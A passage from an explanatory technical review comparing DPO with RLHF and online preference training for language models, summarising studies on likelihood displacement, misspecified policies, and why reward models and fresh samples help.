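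*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the replies in the dataset. Under that objective, if some reply outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in the dataset, the optimal policy cuts the probability of every reply in the dataset to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original value. Because both objectives give the same loss, which kind of solution training finds depends on the network and the optimiser.

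In practice, the probability of preferred replies often falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. This was harmless, because most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". But training a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" made the opposite answer, "Yes", more likely.

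They attribute the preferred reply's loss of probability to similarity between the two replies in the model's internal representations. Lowering the probability of the rejected reply also lowers that of a similar preferred reply. The rest of the update follows the difference between the two, which may have little to do with what makes the preferred reply good. When the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar replies prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred reply directly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that such a term largely stops preferred replies from losing probability, but that models still get worse at tasks outside the training target.

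More DPO training can make a model worse. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred replies that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. DPO's win rate against the original model fell from 51.8% after one pass to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their alternative, SquaredPO, strengthens the penalty on a reply as its probability falls. Its win rate stayed near 51%, which is barely better than the original model.

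### When the policy cannot express the reward

The examples so far allowed the policy to be any distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) drop that assumption in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. In statistics, a model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. They prove that if no allowed policy fits every pair, DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs people compared.

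Their example has three replies with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ favours the first reply at the expense of the second. No value of θ can produce the true gaps in reward.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies. At β = 1, the gap between their implicit rewards is θ and the true gap is 1, so DPO moves θ close to 1. This makes the first reply more likely, as it should, but the same parameter pushes the best reply down from 0.333 to 0.090. Expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. The data can be unlimited and free of errors, and the optimiser perfect. The table shows how the result changes with the mix of comparisons, where J is expected reward minus the KL penalty:

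| Training | θ | Probability of best reply | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 1 | 0.090 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | −0.5 | 0.507 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, mostly second against third | −2 | 0.867 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.995 | 0.664 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

An explicit reward model avoids the problem because its scores don't have to fit the policy's one parameter. Given enough comparisons of every pair, it can learn the difference in reward between the replies in each, even if one pair is a thousand times more common than another. Policy training then finds the best θ for that reward, which can't be worse than the starting point. This advantage depends on the reward model being accurate, and if the second reply almost never appeared in the comparisons, its score would be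 unreliable.

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives DPO some of the same freedom. It adds a numerical adjustment to the implicit reward of each reply in the dataset, and trains these adjustments together with the policy. Without a constraint, the adjustments could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would not need to change. AuxDPO therefore penalises adjustments that would move the policy's parameters away from their starting point if they were treated as rewards. In the example, this forces the first two replies to have equal adjustments, which cancel when the two are compared. The gap between their implicit rewards, 2θ, then has to match the true gap of −1, so θ = −0.5 whatever the mix of comparisons, provided every pair has enough of them. This moves θ in the right direction, but only halfway to the RLHF solution. The method relies on an approximation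 that becomes accurate when β is large and the policy stays close to where it started.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, initially answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when the team trained only a small part of the network. This fits the theory, because a less flexible policy is more likely to be misspecified.

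It is less clear that misspecification explains DPO's failures in full-sized models. Unlike the one-parameter policy, these models can probably fit every recorded pair, because they have far more parameters than their datasets have comparisons. The language-model tests compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two DPO variants, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches RLHF. Attempts to improve on DPO generally have a poor record. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

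## Does training on fixed preferences match online training?

Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change three things at once: whether training is offline or online, whether the reward is implicit or explicit, and whether the loss is contrastive, meaning it compares one reply with another, or a policy gradient.

Online DPO shows that these choices can be made separately, since it combines DPO's loss with the fresh samples and explicit reward model of PPO. The current policy generates several replies to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become the preferred and rejected replies in the usual DPO loss.

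In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model that wrote the training replies, while keeping the DPO loss and the judge the same. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems, with a program checking the answers, and separately on chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the replies. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the replies. In the semi-online runs, the model writing the replies received the latest weights every 5, 10 or 100 updates, and in the online runs, after every update. They also ran GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of replies to each prompt and scores each reply against the group's average.

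| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%), GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 59.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 |

Training on stale replies, rather than replies from the current model, lowered scores by about 5 points in maths and more than 20 in chat. The choice of loss mattered much less. Online DPO and GRPO were level in maths, and in chat each led on one of two benchmarks when GPT-4o was the judge. Updating the model that writes the replies only every 100 steps still gave 58.9% in maths, but was too unstable to use in chat.

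In the maths runs, a program checks each fresh reply against the right answer, so every reply brings new information. Preference training usually has no such check, and the reward model learns from the same comparisons that offline DPO uses, so it is less obvious why fresh samples should help.

### The same loss with fixed and fresh replies

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using T5 models, which were small for the time. They used four public preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. In place of human raters, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel every pair and later to evaluate the trained policies.

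Offline training fitted a 770-million-parameter policy directly to the relabelled pairs. Online training first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs, then used it to label new samples from the policy. Both minimised the IPO loss, a relative of DPO's that pulls the gap between the two replies' log-ratios towards a fixed value.

The team plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the supervised model. For both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. This is over-optimisation, in which fitting the proxy more closely past some point makes the replies worse, as measured by the 11-billion-parameter judge. At equal KL, online training generally won more often. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning probably doesn't explain online training's advantage, because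 the team tried many settings offline and only one online, although earlier work had tuned that one carefully for summarisation.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training won simply because it covered a wider range of replies. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. In the original order, this reproduces the online run, because the starting point and the batches are the same. In random order, most of the advantage disappeared, except on Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm. This fits the later semi-online results, in which replies had to come from a fairly recent version of the policy but not necessarily the latest one.

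Training offline on better replies didn't close the gap either. The team had the final online policy write both replies in each pair and had the 11-billion-parameter judge label the pairs. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the supervised model, and the resulting policy was far worse than the one that wrote its training data. Results were better when at least one reply in each pair came from the supervised model, where training starts. The policy seems to learn little about the replies it does write from comparisons between two replies it would almost never write.

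The offline policies ranked replies more accurately than the online policies but wrote worse ones. Their implicit rewards ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with about half or slightly less for the online policies. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy hardly predicted win rate, so a lower loss on the recorded pairs is a poor guide to whether training is working.

But when the team replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the preferred reply, shuffled online data matched online training. On Chatbot Arena, even the original dataset did about as well. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly for contrastive losses. Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between offline and online training, but slowly.

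### Replies that nobody compared

Coverage is the extent to which the comparisons include the replies a policy might give. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example of what can happen without it. The reference model gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss is minimized whenever the second reply has probability 0 and the first does not, so a policy that gives the first reply 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes it. PPO can't end at this policy, because π* is zero wherever π_ref is zero.

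This contrast depends on a reply having a probability of exactly zero, which Rafailov and colleagues' theorem excludes. If every reply has some probability, RLHF can reach the same bad solutions as DPO when the reward model overrates a reply that nobody compared. Any practical difference then depends on which solution training finds. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts and eight possible replies. DPO raised the probability of one reply that was missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of the missing replies, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from favouring them.

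Training on new replies improved DPO in the language-model experiments, but not always enough to match PPO. After DPO on a safety dataset, 71.8% of a 7-billion-parameter model's replies were safe. Four rounds of iterative DPO, using new replies from the model labeled by a reward model, raised this to 99.9%. PPO's replies were about as safe but much more helpful.

Before training with PPO or DPO, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. It solved 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after iterative DPO, and none after offline DPO. Iterative DPO also failed to improve the model on APPS, another programming set, even though test cases supplied nearly perfect labels.

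That result is hard to reconcile with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that online DPO matched GRPO in maths. One possible reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the preferred reply when all the model's attempts at an APPS problem failed, so half of the pair did not come from the policy. Lanchantin's team skipped prompts where every attempt failed. PPO also needed careful tuning. A basic version cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on the easiest APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, while the best version raised it to 44.4%.

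### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Sampling from the policy adds no human judgements.

Under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then running RL provably gives the same policy as DPO. Suppose the reward model can represent the implicit rewards of the available policies and no others, and that optimisation is perfect. The reward that best fits the data is then the implicit reward of some policy. That policy is optimal for the reward, so RL returns it. DPO returns it too, because it fits the same rewards to the same data with the same loss. The result holds for any number of comparisons, however well they cover the possible responses, although the version with a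 reference model also requires that the policy class contain the best-fitting policy.

In an experiment that trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online DPO to those from offline DPO. Both arms used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of updates. For the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The gap appeared even though the reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy, learned from the same comparisons and had just one extra layer. Online DPO also improved a policy that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels. The improvement showed up in the regularised likelihood that both methods are meant to optimise, so GPT-4o's preferences alone don't explain it.

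"Online" has a weaker meaning here than it does for Lanchantin and colleagues. The policy apparently generated its summaries once, before a round of training, which Lanchantin's team would call offline. The experiment therefore shows the value of having a reward model label the policy's own summaries, not the value of generating new ones throughout training.

Swamy and colleagues then considered several possible explanations. Tang's team had concluded that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy's team objected that this doesn't explain how they help, since their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. Another possible explanation is that offline methods fail to keep the policy near the reference model. But in earlier work, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO did not fully close the gap, and in Swamy's experiments both arms had the same regulariser.

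When the team added prompts that nearly tripled the online training set, the win rate barely moved. This counts against the idea that the extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they add no information, because more of them should then help further.

They also tested whether reward models simply make better use of varied data, using a narrow dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o supplied the labels. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy. But when it started from the supervised model, which had written the labelled summaries, it only matched offline DPO, so the reward model gave no clear advantage there. This fits Tang's finding that data close to the starting policy works best.

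Reward models might also generalise better to unfamiliar replies. The team compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit rewards and with implicit rewards trained without a reference model. The explicit models ranked held-out pairs most accurately, and DPO's implicit rewards ranked them least accurately. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. This supports the explanation but leaves open why the explicit models were already better on familiar data.

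They favour the explanation that judging is simpler than writing. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Writing is similarly hard for a language model, because the right probability for each token depends on how well all the possible continuations would turn out.

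Neural networks often need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. A reward model would then find a simple reward, and RL would have to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies. In principle, DPO would do just as well if it were restricted to that smaller set, but nobody knows how to impose the restriction except by training a reward model first.

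Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is indeed simple. The account also predicts that the online advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. The team tested this in two ways:

- With summaries of only two words, writing needs little planning. Online DPO improved the win rate over offline DPO by about 1 point at most.
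- With ROUGE-L as the reward, a summary scores well if it shares words, in order, with one particular human-written summary. A judge then needs to know that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so there was room to improve.

These tests don't rule out other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so the dataset covers a larger share of them, and better coverage would also shrink the gap. A reward model can't predict an unseen reference summary either, so its labels under ROUGE-L may have been poor. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough comparisons. In the experiments, it stayed at 10–12 points as the dataset grew, which the team attributes to even the full dataset being much too small.

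### Reward accuracy and model capacity

Razin and colleagues reject one version of this account. Their Hamiltonian-cycle test showed that having to write responses can't be the reason implicit rewards are less accurate. But they allow that the difficulty of writing them may explain why DPO's policies are worse than RLHF's.

After training on UltraFeedback, explicit reward models outperformed implicit ones most on held-out pairs from the same dataset, ranking 75.2% correctly compared with 64.6%. The explicit models also scored good and bad replies further apart, which earlier work found makes RL easier to optimise.

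*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* asks which method wins when the networks can't represent what they need to. The answers below assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

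Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy illustrates the bottom-left case. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives an example of this case in which online DPO, even with fresh samples, does no better than offline DPO. In the bottom-right case, RLHF and offline DPO tie if the reward model can represent exactly the policies' implicit rewards, and online DPO can beat both. So proving that RLHF beats DPO, or that online training beats offline, requires assumptions about the networks.

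The same work finds support for learning the reward first when data is limited. It analyses a task with two-token replies in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. With n comparisons, the error of a suitable reward estimator shrinks like (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, while d is 1,000.

DPO loses the benefit of a simple reward because the policy's first-token probabilities must also reflect what is likely to follow. The proof that explicit reward learning has an advantage relies on an estimator that searches directly for a solution with few features, and this search is usually impractical. The guarantee for a faster estimator is too weak to show an advantage where the lower bound on DPO's error applies. In small tests with GPT-2, however, explicit reward learning began to outperform DPO as the number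 of comparisons fell.

### How developers combine the methods

In 2024, Xu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT and Claude used PPO, while DPO often led academic benchmarks. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues called DPO and GRPO the standard methods for aligning language models. GRPO had become popular through its success in training models that reason before they answer, such as DeepSeek-R1.

The distinction between offline and online training is also less sharp in practice, because an offline method becomes effectively online if developers keep refreshing its dataset, as Tang and colleagues point out. Semi-online training has a practical advantage over updating the reply-writing model at every step, because many machines can write replies in parallel while training continues. This saves the most time when replies are slow to produce, as with large models and agents that take many steps.

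Developers can also mix kinds of reward. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO with a checking program for maths and a reward model for chat, and found that the order of training mattered:

| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | ArenaHard chat score, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 |
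| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |

When chat was the last thing the model was trained on, it ended up worse at maths than it was at the start. Fresh samples don't prevent this, because the reward model still determines which of them count as good.
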